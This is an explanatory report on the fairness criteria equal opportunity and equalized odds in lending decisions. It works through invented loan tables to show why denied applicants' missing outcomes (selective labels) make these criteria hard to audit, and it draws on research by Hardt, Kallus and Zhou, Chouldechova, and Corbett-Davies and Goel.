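# Equal opportunity and equalized odds when denied applicants have no recorded outcome

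## The two criteria and the records a lender keeps

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are statistical criteria from algorithmic fairness research for judging whether a decision rule treats groups alike. Researchers apply them to rules that approve loans, pick job candidates or release defendants before trial. If a lender approves 80% of the men who would repay a loan but only 60% of the women who would, it violates equal opportunity, regardless of its overall approval rates. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates for the men and women who would not repay.

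Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced both criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, with lending as their main example. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness and machine learning textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, traces similar criteria to research on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s, including work on how the SAT predicted the grades of Black and white students. Lending is a good example because the decision is yes or no, the outcome seems easy to define, and the law restricts discrimination. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits.

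### Decisions, groups and outcomes

Both criteria require three facts about every applicant. The decision D is 1 if the lender approves the applicant and 0 if it denies them. The group G is A or B. The outcome if approved, Y, is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default.

The definition of Y includes "if approved" because a denied applicant has no loan to default on. Recording "no default" for her would be accurate but would not show whether she would have defaulted on a loan. Statisticians call Y a potential outcome, meaning the result that would follow from a particular decision, even if the lender decided otherwise.

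*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) shows what can go wrong when an analyst uses the recorded outcome instead of the outcome that would have occurred without intervention. In its invented example, a school district assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. The district already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who do. In both groups, a risk tool flags 80% of the students who go on to fail and 10% of those who pass, so it satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes. But some students passed only because they had a tutor, and the tool flags just 10% of them. If tutoring prevents failure for half of the tutored students who would otherwise fail, the tool flags 59% of the minority students who need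 help and 66% of the majority students who do.

A denied applicant can be seen as having an outcome that nobody observes, or as having no outcome at all, since there is no repayment without a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) allows either reading. Taken literally as statements about all applicants, the two criteria require every applicant to have an outcome. Someone with no value of Y is neither a person who would repay nor a person who would default, so she is left out of both comparisons.

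Y also reduces repayment to a yes or no, although defaults differ in how much of the debt the lender recovers and how long the borrower has to catch up. In the Federal Reserve data that *Classification* analyses, a person can count as a bad risk by falling 90 days behind on a single account. A different cut-off would move people between the two outcomes and could change whether the same lender meets the criteria. The example below assumes that the lender has chosen a definition of default and knows every applicant's group.

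Three rates follow, each for one group g at a time:

- The **base rate** is the share of all applicants in the group who would repay: P(Y = 1 | G = g).
- The **true positive rate** is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g).
- The **false positive rate** is the share of applicants who would default that the lender approves: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g).

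The vertical bar means "among". The true positive rate is the probability of approval among people in group g who would repay.

"Positive" here means repayment. Many papers on credit risk use 1 for default instead, and *Classification* notes that this often causes confusion, since it turns false positives into false negatives. A creditworthy applicant whom the lender denies is a false negative here. If default and denial are coded as 1, the same applicant is a false positive.

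### What each criterion requires

Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rate is the same in both groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds holds when that equation is true and the false positive rates match as well:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues state equalized odds more compactly by requiring that the decision be independent of group membership, given the outcome. Group membership may be correlated with approval, but only to the extent that it is correlated with repayment. The textbook's name for this condition is separation.

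In an example from Google's *Fairness* teaching material, a college considers 80 majority candidates, 35 of them qualified, and 20 minority candidates, 15 of them qualified. It admits 14 majority and 6 minority candidates, all of them qualified. The true positive rates are 14 out of 35 and 6 out of 15, both 40%, so equal opportunity holds. The college admits no unqualified candidates, so both false positive rates are zero and equalized odds holds too. Overall admission rates still differ, at 17.5% for the majority and 30% for the minority.

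Demographic parity, a rival criterion, requires the same overall approval rate in every group. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds largely because they were dissatisfied with it. They object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving creditworthy people in one group and an equal percentage of carelessly chosen people in the other. They also point out that when repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out a lender who approves exactly the people who would repay, whereas equalized odds always permits such a lender.

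**Predictive parity** requires the repayment rate among approved applicants, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = g), to be the same in every group. It's easy to confuse with equal opportunity because both count approved applicants who repay. Predictive parity divides that count by the number of applicants approved, while the true positive rate used in equal opportunity divides it by the number who would repay.

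Equal opportunity protects applicants who would repay by requiring the lender to approve them at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among applicants who would default. This stricter condition usually costs the lender more, and the lender cannot meet it by predicting well only for the majority group.

Critics object that both criteria condition on the outcome, Y. This treats repayment as a measure of who merits a loan, but repayment may itself reflect earlier injustice, for instance if one group has had less chance to build up savings. *Classification* accepts this objection but adds that it applies equally to training any predictive model on such an outcome. That seems right, and it means that any flaw in the lender's definition of success carries over to an audit with either criterion.

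### What the lender has on file

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A it approved 700, of whom 630 repaid and 70 defaulted, and denied 300. In group B it approved 500, of whom 450 repaid and 50 defaulted, and denied 500. This invented example treats the counts as exact, ignoring random variation.

Every applicant belongs in one of four cells, according to the lender's decision and whether the applicant would repay if approved. Let *a* be the number of denied applicants in group A who would have repaid, and *b* the corresponding number in group B.

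| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, approved** | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| **Group A, denied** | *a* (unknown) | 300 − *a* (unknown) | 300 |
| **Group B, approved** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **Group B, denied** | *b* (unknown) | 500 − *b* (unknown) | 500 |

For each group, the lender knows how many approved applicants repaid and how many defaulted. It also knows how many applicants it denied, but not how many of them would have repaid. That number would complete the group's table, but it can't be worked out from the existing records.

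Some fairness criteria can be checked without knowing how many denied applicants would have repaid. The lender approved 70% of group A and 50% of group B, so it fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Valdrighi and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their study because an auditor can estimate it directly without any repayment data. Predictive parity can also be checked, since it concerns only approved applicants. Of those approved, 630 out of 700 repaid in group A and 450 out of 500 in group B, which is 90% in both groups. A critic who cites the approval rates and a defender who cites the repayment rates are both reading the records correctly, but neither has calculated a true positive rate.

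To compute one, the lender has to divide the people it approved who would repay by *all* the people who would repay:

- True positive rate: 630 / (630 + *a*) in group A and 450 / (450 + *b*) in group B.
- False positive rate: 70 / (370 − *a*) in group A and 50 / (550 − *b*) in group B.

The numerators are complete because everyone in them got a loan, but the denominators also include denied applicants, whose outcomes are unknown. The base rates, (630 + *a*) / 1,000 and (450 + *b*) / 1,000, depend on the same missing outcomes. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both cover all applicants, including those denied, and equal opportunity exists to protect creditworthy people whom the lender turned away. The lender's records, however, lack outcomes for 30% of group A and 50% of group B.

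Hardt and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome, both for their criteria and for their method of correcting an unfair score. They acknowledge that reliable outcome data is not always available. Google's college example relies on the same assumption. Its table lists 21 qualified majority candidates and 9 qualified minority candidates among the rejected, and the 40% figures depend on these counts, which an admissions office does not have.

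### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when the decision under study determines whose outcomes are recorded. The people with recorded outcomes are therefore not a random sample of the population, because they were chosen, presumably for reasons related to their likely outcomes.

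In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes running into the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the company's loan officers had approved an applicant the new system would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted. When they had refused an applicant the system would have approved, there was no loan, so he couldn't check how the system would do when lending to new people, which the company also needed to know.

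Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, distinguish the two populations by stating explicitly whom each criterion covers. For equal opportunity, the quantity to compare across groups becomes P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g, E), where E is a condition such as "applied for a loan" or "received a loan in the past". A lender who means to treat applicants fairly needs this quantity to be equal across groups when E is "applied", but historical loan files support the calculation only when E is "received a loan". A new rule that satisfies the criterion for past borrowers can therefore fail it for the people who will apply.

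In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) likewise define disparities over the full population, including people with no recorded outcome. They warn that treating approved applicants as if they were all the applicants, an approach called "known good-bad" in credit scoring, can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness. This report calls that approach the approved-only calculation. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when a lender uses it to check its own past decisions for equal opportunity, the measured gap is always zero.

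The same problem arises outside lending. A judge learns whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing the defendant, and an employer learns how well a candidate does the job only by hiring the candidate. Child-welfare agencies build risk tools from the reports that caseworkers chose to follow up, so the decision that produces the data is unwelcome, whereas in lending it is the one applicants want. Economists studied the general problem well before machine learning researchers did, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on selectively observed data by James Heckman in 1979 and Charles Manski in 1989. In the paper's bail example, accuracy figures from released defendants alone can make a risk tool look better than it is if the people whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended.

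## Computing and enforcing the criteria when every outcome is known

Suppose an auditor could learn whether each denied applicant would have repaid a loan. In group A, 120 of the 300 denied applicants would have repaid, and in group B, 300 of the 500 would have. With these two counts, the auditor can complete the table and compute every rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 630 | 450 |
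| Approved, would default | 70 | 50 |
| Denied, would repay | 120 | 300 |
| Denied, would default | 180 | 200 |
| **Base rate** | 750 / 1,000 = 75% | 750 / 1,000 = 75% |
| **True positive rate** | 630 / 750 = 84% | 450 / 750 = 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 70 / 250 = 28% | 50 / 250 = 20% |

The lender fails equal opportunity by 24 percentage points. It also fails equalized odds, because the false positive rates differ by 8 points. Overall creditworthiness can't explain the gap, because three quarters of the applicants in each group would repay. The groups differ in the applicants the lender denied, of whom 40% were good risks in group A and 60% in group B. The lender's files don't show this difference, because approved applicants repaid at the same 90% rate in both groups.

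### Correcting a yes-or-no decision

Hardt and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the existing rule unchanged. The lender looks only at the rule's decision and the applicant's group, and overturns some decisions so that the criterion holds.

They draw each group as a point on a plane, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Group A is at (28%, 84%) and group B at (20%, 60%). A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would be at (0%, 100%), the top left corner. Equal opportunity holds when the two points are at the same height, and equalized odds holds when they coincide.

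For each group, the lender can follow the rule's decisions, reverse them all, approve everyone or deny everyone. In group A these policies give the points (28%, 84%), (72%, 16%), (100%, 100%) and (0%, 0%). By choosing among them at random, the lender can reach any point in the four-sided figure with those corners (their convex hull), but no point outside it. To satisfy equalized odds, it needs a point inside both groups' figures, and it will want the cheapest one.

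Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write this search as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, with four unknown probabilities. In group A, let p₁ be the chance of a loan for someone the original rule approved and p₀ the chance for someone it denied. Let q₁ and q₀ be the same chances in group B. Equalized odds then requires two equations to hold:

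- Among people who would repay: 0.84 p₁ + 0.16 p₀ = 0.60 q₁ + 0.40 q₀
- Among people who would default: 0.28 p₁ + 0.72 p₀ = 0.20 q₁ + 0.80 q₀

Under the current rule, p₁ and q₁ are 1 and the other two are 0, so both equations fail. Equal opportunity requires only the equation for people who would repay.

The lender can achieve equal opportunity by approving 60% of group B's denied applicants at random (q₀ = 0.6). That makes 300 new loans, 180 to people who would repay and 120 to people who would default. B's true positive rate rises to 630 / 750, or 84%, the same as group A's. But its false positive rate rises from 20% to 170 / 250, or 68%, so the lender is much further from equalized odds than before.

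To match group A to B's new point as well, the lender would have to withdraw 80 of A's approvals at random and approve 180 of A's denied applicants. This would take loans from 72 people who would repay, give loans to 72 others who would repay, and add 100 defaults overall.

The other way is to withdraw 200 of group A's 700 approvals at random (p₁ = 5/7), 180 from people who would have repaid and 20 from people who would have defaulted. Group A then has 450 approved applicants who repay and 50 who default, the same as group B, and equalized odds holds. The lender has met the stricter criterion by making creditworthy people in group A worse off, and nobody in group B has gained.

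Neither criterion determines whether the lender should withdraw loans from group A or approve more in group B, so the choice depends on cost. Suppose a default loses the lender L times what a repaid loan earns. Random withdrawals in group A give up nine good loans for every default they avoid, so each good loan given up costs 1 − L/9. Random approvals in group B add two defaults for every three good loans, so each good loan gained costs 2L/3 − 1. These costs are equal when L is 18/7, or about 2.6. For any L between that and 9, where even the approved loans stop being profitable, the cheapest way to achieve equal opportunity is to withdraw loans from group A. Hardt and colleagues set L at 82/18, about 4.6, in their case study, which is well within this range.

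The answer also depends on what the lender wants to minimize. Awasthi and colleagues minimize the number of wrong decisions, so denying an applicant who would repay counts the same as approving one who would default. By that measure, the best rule in the example that satisfies equalized odds is to approve all 2,000 applicants. It makes 500 mistakes, compared with 540 under the lender's present rule.

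### Correcting a score

Random approvals are wasteful because the lender ignores everything it knows about the people it denied. Most lenders have a score that ranks applicants, and approve those above a cut-off. Each possible cut-off gives one pair of false and true positive rates. Moving the cut-off from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%). The higher the curve, the better the score separates people who would repay from people who would default. For the correction, the lender draws one curve per group.

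To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender draws a horizontal line across the curves and gives each group the cut-off where its curve meets the line. As long as the curves have no jumps, the lender does not need to randomize any decisions. Any height satisfies the criterion, so the lender looks for the one that costs it least. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost is a convex function of the true positive rate, meaning that it has a single valley, so a simple numerical search finds the minimum.

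Equalized odds is harder because the groups must share a single point, and their curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. The lender can solve this with a randomized threshold. It picks two cut-offs for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, denies everyone below the lower one, and flips a weighted coin for applicants in between. This lets it reach any point between the group's curve and the diagonal. Every group can therefore reach the points that lie under all the curves, and the best of these are on whichever curve is lowest, so the results for all groups are limited by the group that the score predicts worst.

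Suppose a better score splits B's 500 denied applicants into 200, of whom 180 would repay, and 300, of whom 120 would. If the lender lowered B's cut-off just enough to admit the 200, group B would have 630 good loans and 70 bad ones, the same as group A. Both criteria would hold, nobody in group A would lose a loan, and B's extra loans would bring 20 defaults instead of the 120 from random approvals.

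Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the exact probability of repayment given everything on record, no other rule that satisfies the criterion does better than the corrected one, however it was trained. If the score only approximates that probability, the extra loss is at most 2√2 (about 2.8) times the distance between the score and the probability. To measure this distance, they take people in the same group with the same outcome and compare the shares that the score and the probability place above the same cut-off. The distance is the largest difference across all groups, outcomes and cut-offs. They still treat the correction as a last resort, for when the decision-maker can no longer get better features or more data.

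The correction requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and it approves some applicants in one group while denying applicants with the same score in another. A lender that did this by race or sex would risk a challenge under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender also needs correct group data to compute the correction. Awasthi and colleagues examine what happens when that data puts some people in the wrong group but the lender has the correct groups when it applies the rule.

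Suppose that, in the example, 20% of each group are recorded as members of the other, regardless of outcome or decision. The measured true positive rates are then 79.2% and 64.8%, a gap of 14.4 points instead of 24. The lender would withdraw too few of A's approvals, about 18% instead of 29%, and leave a true gap of nearly 9 points, which is still better than no correction. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the correction never widens a gap if the recording mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decision, given the outcome and true group, and if the two groups' mistake rates for each outcome add up to no more than 100%. They also found cases where even moderate violations of these conditions gave the "fair" rule larger gaps than the original rule.

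The correction, like the criteria, requires outcomes for denied applicants. A correction computed only from past borrowers can leave what Kallus and Zhou call residual unfairness.

### The credit-score case study

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people. They counted a person as defaulting if any account fell at least 90 days behind in the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans. For each fairness rule, they found the most profitable cut-offs and compared the profit with that of an unconstrained lender, which could set the most profitable cut-off for each group.

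| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all groups ("race blind") | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The score predicted default best for white people, and under equalized odds the lender could not use that extra accuracy. It also lent more cautiously overall, so people in every group who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan. The single cut-off cost almost nothing, but among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian people.

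These profit figures illustrate the method but are a poor guide to what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome because a high default rate makes the differences between the rules easier to see. They estimate that an 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan.

The outcomes in the founding example of equal opportunity in lending came from credit files that covered many lenders. The Federal Reserve Board had obtained the full credit records, as of June 2003, of 301,536 anonymous people, and TransUnion updated them in December 2004. The Board described these people as a nationally representative random sample of individuals, so the data were not limited to one lender's customers. Someone whom a particular bank had refused in 2003 could still have an outcome in the data, because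 the files covered that person's accounts with other creditors. The example therefore did not have the missing outcomes that a lender faces when it audits itself. However, the sample excluded people with no credit record, and the outcomes showed how people handled the credit they had, not how they would have handled a loan they were refused.

Hardt and colleagues write that their notion of fairness "requires access to observed outcomes such as default rates in the loan setting". They add that supervised learning, which trains models on examples with known answers, also needs observed outcomes, and they take its success as a sign that many applications have them. A lender with only its own files lacks them for the applicants it denied.

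### One cut-off, different error rates

Even with full data, people could still disagree about what a gap means. In the example, the lender's records might sort applicants into two levels of risk. Group A would have 700 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 300 with a 40% chance, and group B would have 500 people at 90% and 500 at 60%. The lender approves all applicants with at least an 80% chance. This produces the table at the start of this section, with its 24-point gap, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

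Suppose instead that group B has the same mix as group A, 700 people at 90% and 300 at 40%, and that the lender approves only 500 of the 700 at 90%. The table is the same again, but this time the lender has refused 200 people in group B whom it would have approved in group A.

Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make it their main objection to criteria based on error rates. A lender's decisions about applicants near the cut-off show whether it holds everyone to the same standard. A true positive rate averages over everyone who would repay, including people so safe that any lender would approve them, so it can change even if the lender treats people the same way as before. If 250 more people from group B applied, all certain to repay and all approved, B's true positive rate would rise from 60% to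 70%, but the 300 creditworthy people whom the lender denied would be no better off.

Most of this work concerns judges who detain or release defendants before trial, and it codes both crime and detention as 1. Equal false positive rates then mean that defendants who would not commit a crime if released are detained at the same rate in each group, which this report calls equal opportunity.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that the rule with the greatest net benefit applies a single risk cut-off to everyone. The best rule with equal false positive rates uses a different cut-off for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate the effect with data from Broward County, Florida. If the ideal cut-off for detention were a 25% risk of violent crime, equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of 17% for white defendants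 and 31% for Black defendants. Judges would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk. They argue that Black communities could lose too, because much violent crime happens within communities and judges would release riskier people into them.

Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should bear the burden of uncertain predictions, because it can invest in improving them. When a lender uses a single cut-off and predicts badly for a small group, applicants in that group who would repay are denied loans. Equal opportunity shifts this burden to the lender.

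Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal error rates need not come from bad information. In the Broward data, the risk estimates were slightly more accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75. AUC is the chance that the estimates rank a random person who reoffends above a random person who doesn't. Yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Discarding information can even equalize the rates. When they blurred the estimates for Black defendants enough to make the false positive rates equal, the AUC for those defendants fell to 0.57, little better than guessing.

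This reply is strong where base rates differ, as in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. It is weaker where base rates match. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves, the spread of risk around a group's average depends on how well the recorded data predict the outcome. So when two groups have the same base rate, as in the running example, a gap in true positive rates means that the lender either predicts repayment less well for group B or holds that group to a stricter standard. An auditor would want to know about both, though only the stricter standard is unequal treatment in the usual legal sense. The marginal outcome test checks for a stricter standard directly by comparing repayment among the last people approved in each group.

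Hardt and colleagues themselves show that no criterion computed only from outcomes, groups and scores can settle whether a score is fair. They construct two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, the most accurate score uses group membership or a proxy for it, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the second, it uses only something like wealth, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Many people would object to the score only in the first scenario, but outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both, so any such criterion gives the same result. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as grounds for a closer look, and don't claim that it proves discrimination or that passing proves fairness.

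### The conflict with predictive parity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the error rates to predictive parity with one equation. She codes reoffending as 1, but the same relation holds with repayment as the positive outcome. Write p for a group's base rate and R for the repayment rate among its approved applicants:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − R) / R × true positive rate

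The ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is (1 − R) / R. It is also the false positive rate times the share who would default, divided by the true positive rate times the share who would repay. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the equation.

If R is the same in both groups but p is not, the two groups can't have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate unless the lender approves nobody or never approves a defaulter. In the running example p is 75% in both groups, so this conflict doesn't arise. After the lender withdraws 200 of A's approvals, the groups have the same true positive rate, false positive rate, repayment rate and approval rate.

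Equalized odds and predictive parity would conflict if only 150 of B's 500 denied applicants would have repaid, instead of 300, making B's base rate 60%. With R at 90% in both groups, the false positive rate must be a third of the true positive rate in group A and a sixth of it in group B. If the lender applied A's rates to both groups, approving 84% of good risks and 28% of bad risks, it would lend to 504 people in group B who would repay and 112 who would default. Only 82% of B's borrowers would then repay, against 90% of A's, so the lender would fail predictive parity. Its records would be the same whether 150 or 300 of the denied applicants would have repaid, so it can't tell whether it faces this conflict.

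Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions. The first is that a score of 70% means that, in each group, 70% of the people who get it have the positive outcome, and likewise for every other score. The second is that the average score among people with the positive outcome is equal across groups, and the third is the same for people without it. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies to human judgment as much as to algorithms.

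These results became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica reported that among Broward County defendants whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Its developer answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. Reoffending rates in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool that satisfied predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

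Corbett-Davies and Goel are not troubled by the theorems because they regard the conflicting criteria as poor measures of fairness. The philosopher Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects only error rates as a measure of fairness. He imagines a teacher marking papers that deserve either an A or a B. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 a B, and in the second the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are wrong. But 2 of the 20 A papers in the first section (10%) wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in the second (40%). A student in the second section complains that the marking is unfair to that section. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish for the other section, where the same paper would have carried the same risk of a mistake. If nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, he argues, nobody has a complaint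 of unfairness between groups.

The argument works if one holds the paper fixed and moves the student from one section to the other. A defender of equal opportunity would instead hold merit fixed and ask how many of the students who deserved an A got one, which is 90% in one section and 60% in the other. So the disagreement is about whether to judge a decision-maker's fairness by what it could know at the time or by what people would have done. Long grants that error rates matter indirectly, because a high rate of needless detention can do compounding damage to a community, and a gap in error rates may be a sign that the scores overstate one group's risk.

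### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

All of this assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcome "label bias" and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. Courts record arrests and convictions, and two people who commit the same offence can have different records if police patrol one person's neighbourhood more heavily. Long points out that COMPAS has this problem because its makers say it predicts reoffending but can check it only against rearrest.

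Corbett-Davies and Goel think this criticism mostly fails for lending, because failure to pay is itself the event the lender cares about. That seems right for loans that were made, provided the lender records defaults the same way for everyone. If its staff gave struggling borrowers in group A, but not those in group B, an extra month to catch up, some of B's recorded defaults would result from the difference in treatment.

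A denied applicant has no recorded outcome, biased or not. Corbett-Davies and Goel think researchers can partly get around this problem by using the element of chance in human decisions, since different officials may decide similar cases differently.

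## What the calculation shows when denied applicants are left out

A lender with no outcomes for the people it denied can still apply the formulas to the people it approved. The result is uninformative when the lender is checking its own past approvals and denials, and when it is testing a new model on old loan files, the result looks plausible but can be far from the true value.

### Judging past decisions

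Once the lender drops everyone it denied, the denominator of the true positive rate contains only approved applicants who repaid, and so does the numerator:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, D = 1, G = g) = 1

In the running example, the true positive rate is 630 / 630 in group A and 450 / 450 in group B. The false positive rate is 70 / 70 in group A and 50 / 50 in group B. Both rates are 100% in both groups, so the lender passes equalized odds with no gap, although the completed table in the previous section showed a 24-point gap in true positive rates. If the lender had approved one creditworthy applicant from group B and denied the other 749, it would still pass equal opportunity.

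The proof by Valdrighi and colleagues covers only equal opportunity, but the same algebra applies to the false positive rate. They also examine two criteria for which the gap among approved applicants can take any value, but a gap of zero doesn't show that the criterion is met among all applicants. The first, accuracy parity, requires the lender to make the right decision equally often in each group. With full outcomes, the lender in the example decided correctly for 810 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 650 of 1,000 in group B. Among approved applicants, it decided correctly for 90% in both groups, so the 16-point gap disappears. The second, qualification parity, compares base rates. Restricted to approved applicants, it compares borrowers' repayment rates, which is predictive parity.

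An analyst who sees 100% in every cell will probably notice that something is wrong, but a computer program will use the figures anyway. Valdrighi and colleagues study systems that learn a lending policy over many rounds of decisions and are penalized for treating groups unequally. If the software computes the equal opportunity penalty from approved applicants only, the penalty is zero for every policy and has no effect on what the system learns. A penalty for unequal base rates can do harm, because the system can reduce it by approving people with similar repayment rates in both groups, whatever the denied applicants are like.

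Counting every denied applicant as a default doesn't fix the audit, because it assumes that every denial was correct. The true positive rates stay at 100%, and the false positive rates become 70 / 370, or 19%, in group A and 50 / 550, or 9%, in group B. The lender therefore appears to approve every good risk in both groups and to deny a larger share of bad risks in group B than in group A.

### Testing a new model on old loans

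A new model can disagree with the old decisions, so its rates are not 100% by construction. Suppose the lender's files contain a score that divides applicants into high and low:

| | Applicants | Approved | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, high score** | 800 | 600 | 570 |
| **Group A, low score** | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| **Group B, high score** | 600 | 400 | 380 |
| **Group B, low score** | 400 | 100 | 70 |

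The totals are the same as before. The lender is considering a rule that approves every high scorer and denies every low scorer, and it tests the rule on its past borrowers. In group A, 570 of the 630 borrowers who repaid had high scores, so the approved-only true positive rate is 90.5%. In group B, 380 of 450 did, or 84.4%. Among borrowers who did not repay, 30 of 70 in group A and 20 of 50 in group B had high scores, so the false positive rates are 43% and 40%. Gaps of 6 and 3 percentage points would not alarm many lenders.

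But these rates describe only the applicants the old loan officers approved. The officers approved 75% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers in group A, and 67% and 25% in group B. Low scorers, whom the new rule rejects, are therefore scarcer in the loan files than among applicants, especially in group B. Leaving out denied applicants makes the rule look better than it is for both groups, particularly for B. Correcting for this triples the gap to about 19 points, as the section on estimating missing outcomes shows.

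### Residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou consider a lender that treats the approved-only rates as correct and adjusts its rule until they match. In the example, the lender could approve 39% of B's low scorers at random. The rule would then approve about 407 of the 450 group B borrowers who repaid, which is 90.5%, the same as in group A. The measured gap is now zero, but with the same correction as before, a gap of 6.5 points remains among all applicants. This is the residual unfairness mentioned in the previous section.

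Kallus and Zhou trace the error in the approved-only gap to one number per group. Let Δ be a group's true positive rate among all applicants minus its true positive rate among approved applicants. By subtraction, the gap among all applicants equals the approved-only gap plus Δ for group A minus Δ for group B. If a rule has equal approved-only rates, the gap among all applicants is just the difference between the two Δs. For the rule that approves only high scorers, the gap among all applicants is 6 points plus about 13. The approved-only gap is correct when Δ is the same for both groups, even if the approved-only rates are wrong.

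The Δs differ when the old decisions gave one group more of what Kallus and Zhou call the benefit of the doubt. In the strong form, the creditworthy people whom the lender approved in group A have lower scores than creditworthy people in group A generally, while those approved in group B have higher scores than creditworthy people in group B generally. Every rule that equalizes the approved-only rates then disadvantages group B, except the trivial rules that approve everyone or no one. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that this condition rarely holds, because a lender that wants to be repaid will prefer high scorers in every group. In the weaker and more realistic form, the lender favours high scorers in both groups but approves people further down the list in group A. Equalized rules then disadvantage group B over some range of cut-offs. The officers in the running example did this when they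 approved half of A's low scorers and a quarter of B's.

Kallus and Zhou test equal opportunity on 100,000 simulated loan applicants, split evenly between two groups. The recorded data are the number of bank accounts, which is higher on average in the advantaged group, and the number of late payments, which is higher on average in the disadvantaged group. The lender approves applicants at random, with a probability that rises with their chance of repaying, and the simulation hides the outcomes of everyone the lender denied. If an analyst picks cut-offs that give both groups the same true positive rate among approved applicants, at any level from 58% to 95%, the disadvantaged group has a lower true positive rate than the advantaged group among all applicants. For any cut-off in the advantaged group, the analyst sets the matching cut-off in the disadvantaged group higher than full data would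 justify.

Which group loses depends on what the past screening was based on, so it is not always the poorer or younger one. Using real credit card data, Kallus and Zhou treat accepted cardholders as the whole population, compare people above and below the median age of about 32, and hide the outcomes of the 10% with the lowest incomes. Equalized rules then disadvantage younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead hide the outcomes of the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the rules disadvantage older people.

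Not every kind of prejudice in past approvals distorts the approved-only rates. Suppose a lender approved 70% of group A and 50% of group B by lottery, ignoring everything else. Its treatment of group B would be indefensible, but its borrowers in each group would be a random sample of that group's applicants. A new model's approved-only rates would then be correct apart from chance. Kallus and Zhou prove this and conclude that the distortion arises when past decisions combined group membership with other characteristics, as they usually do.

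### The stop-and-frisk study

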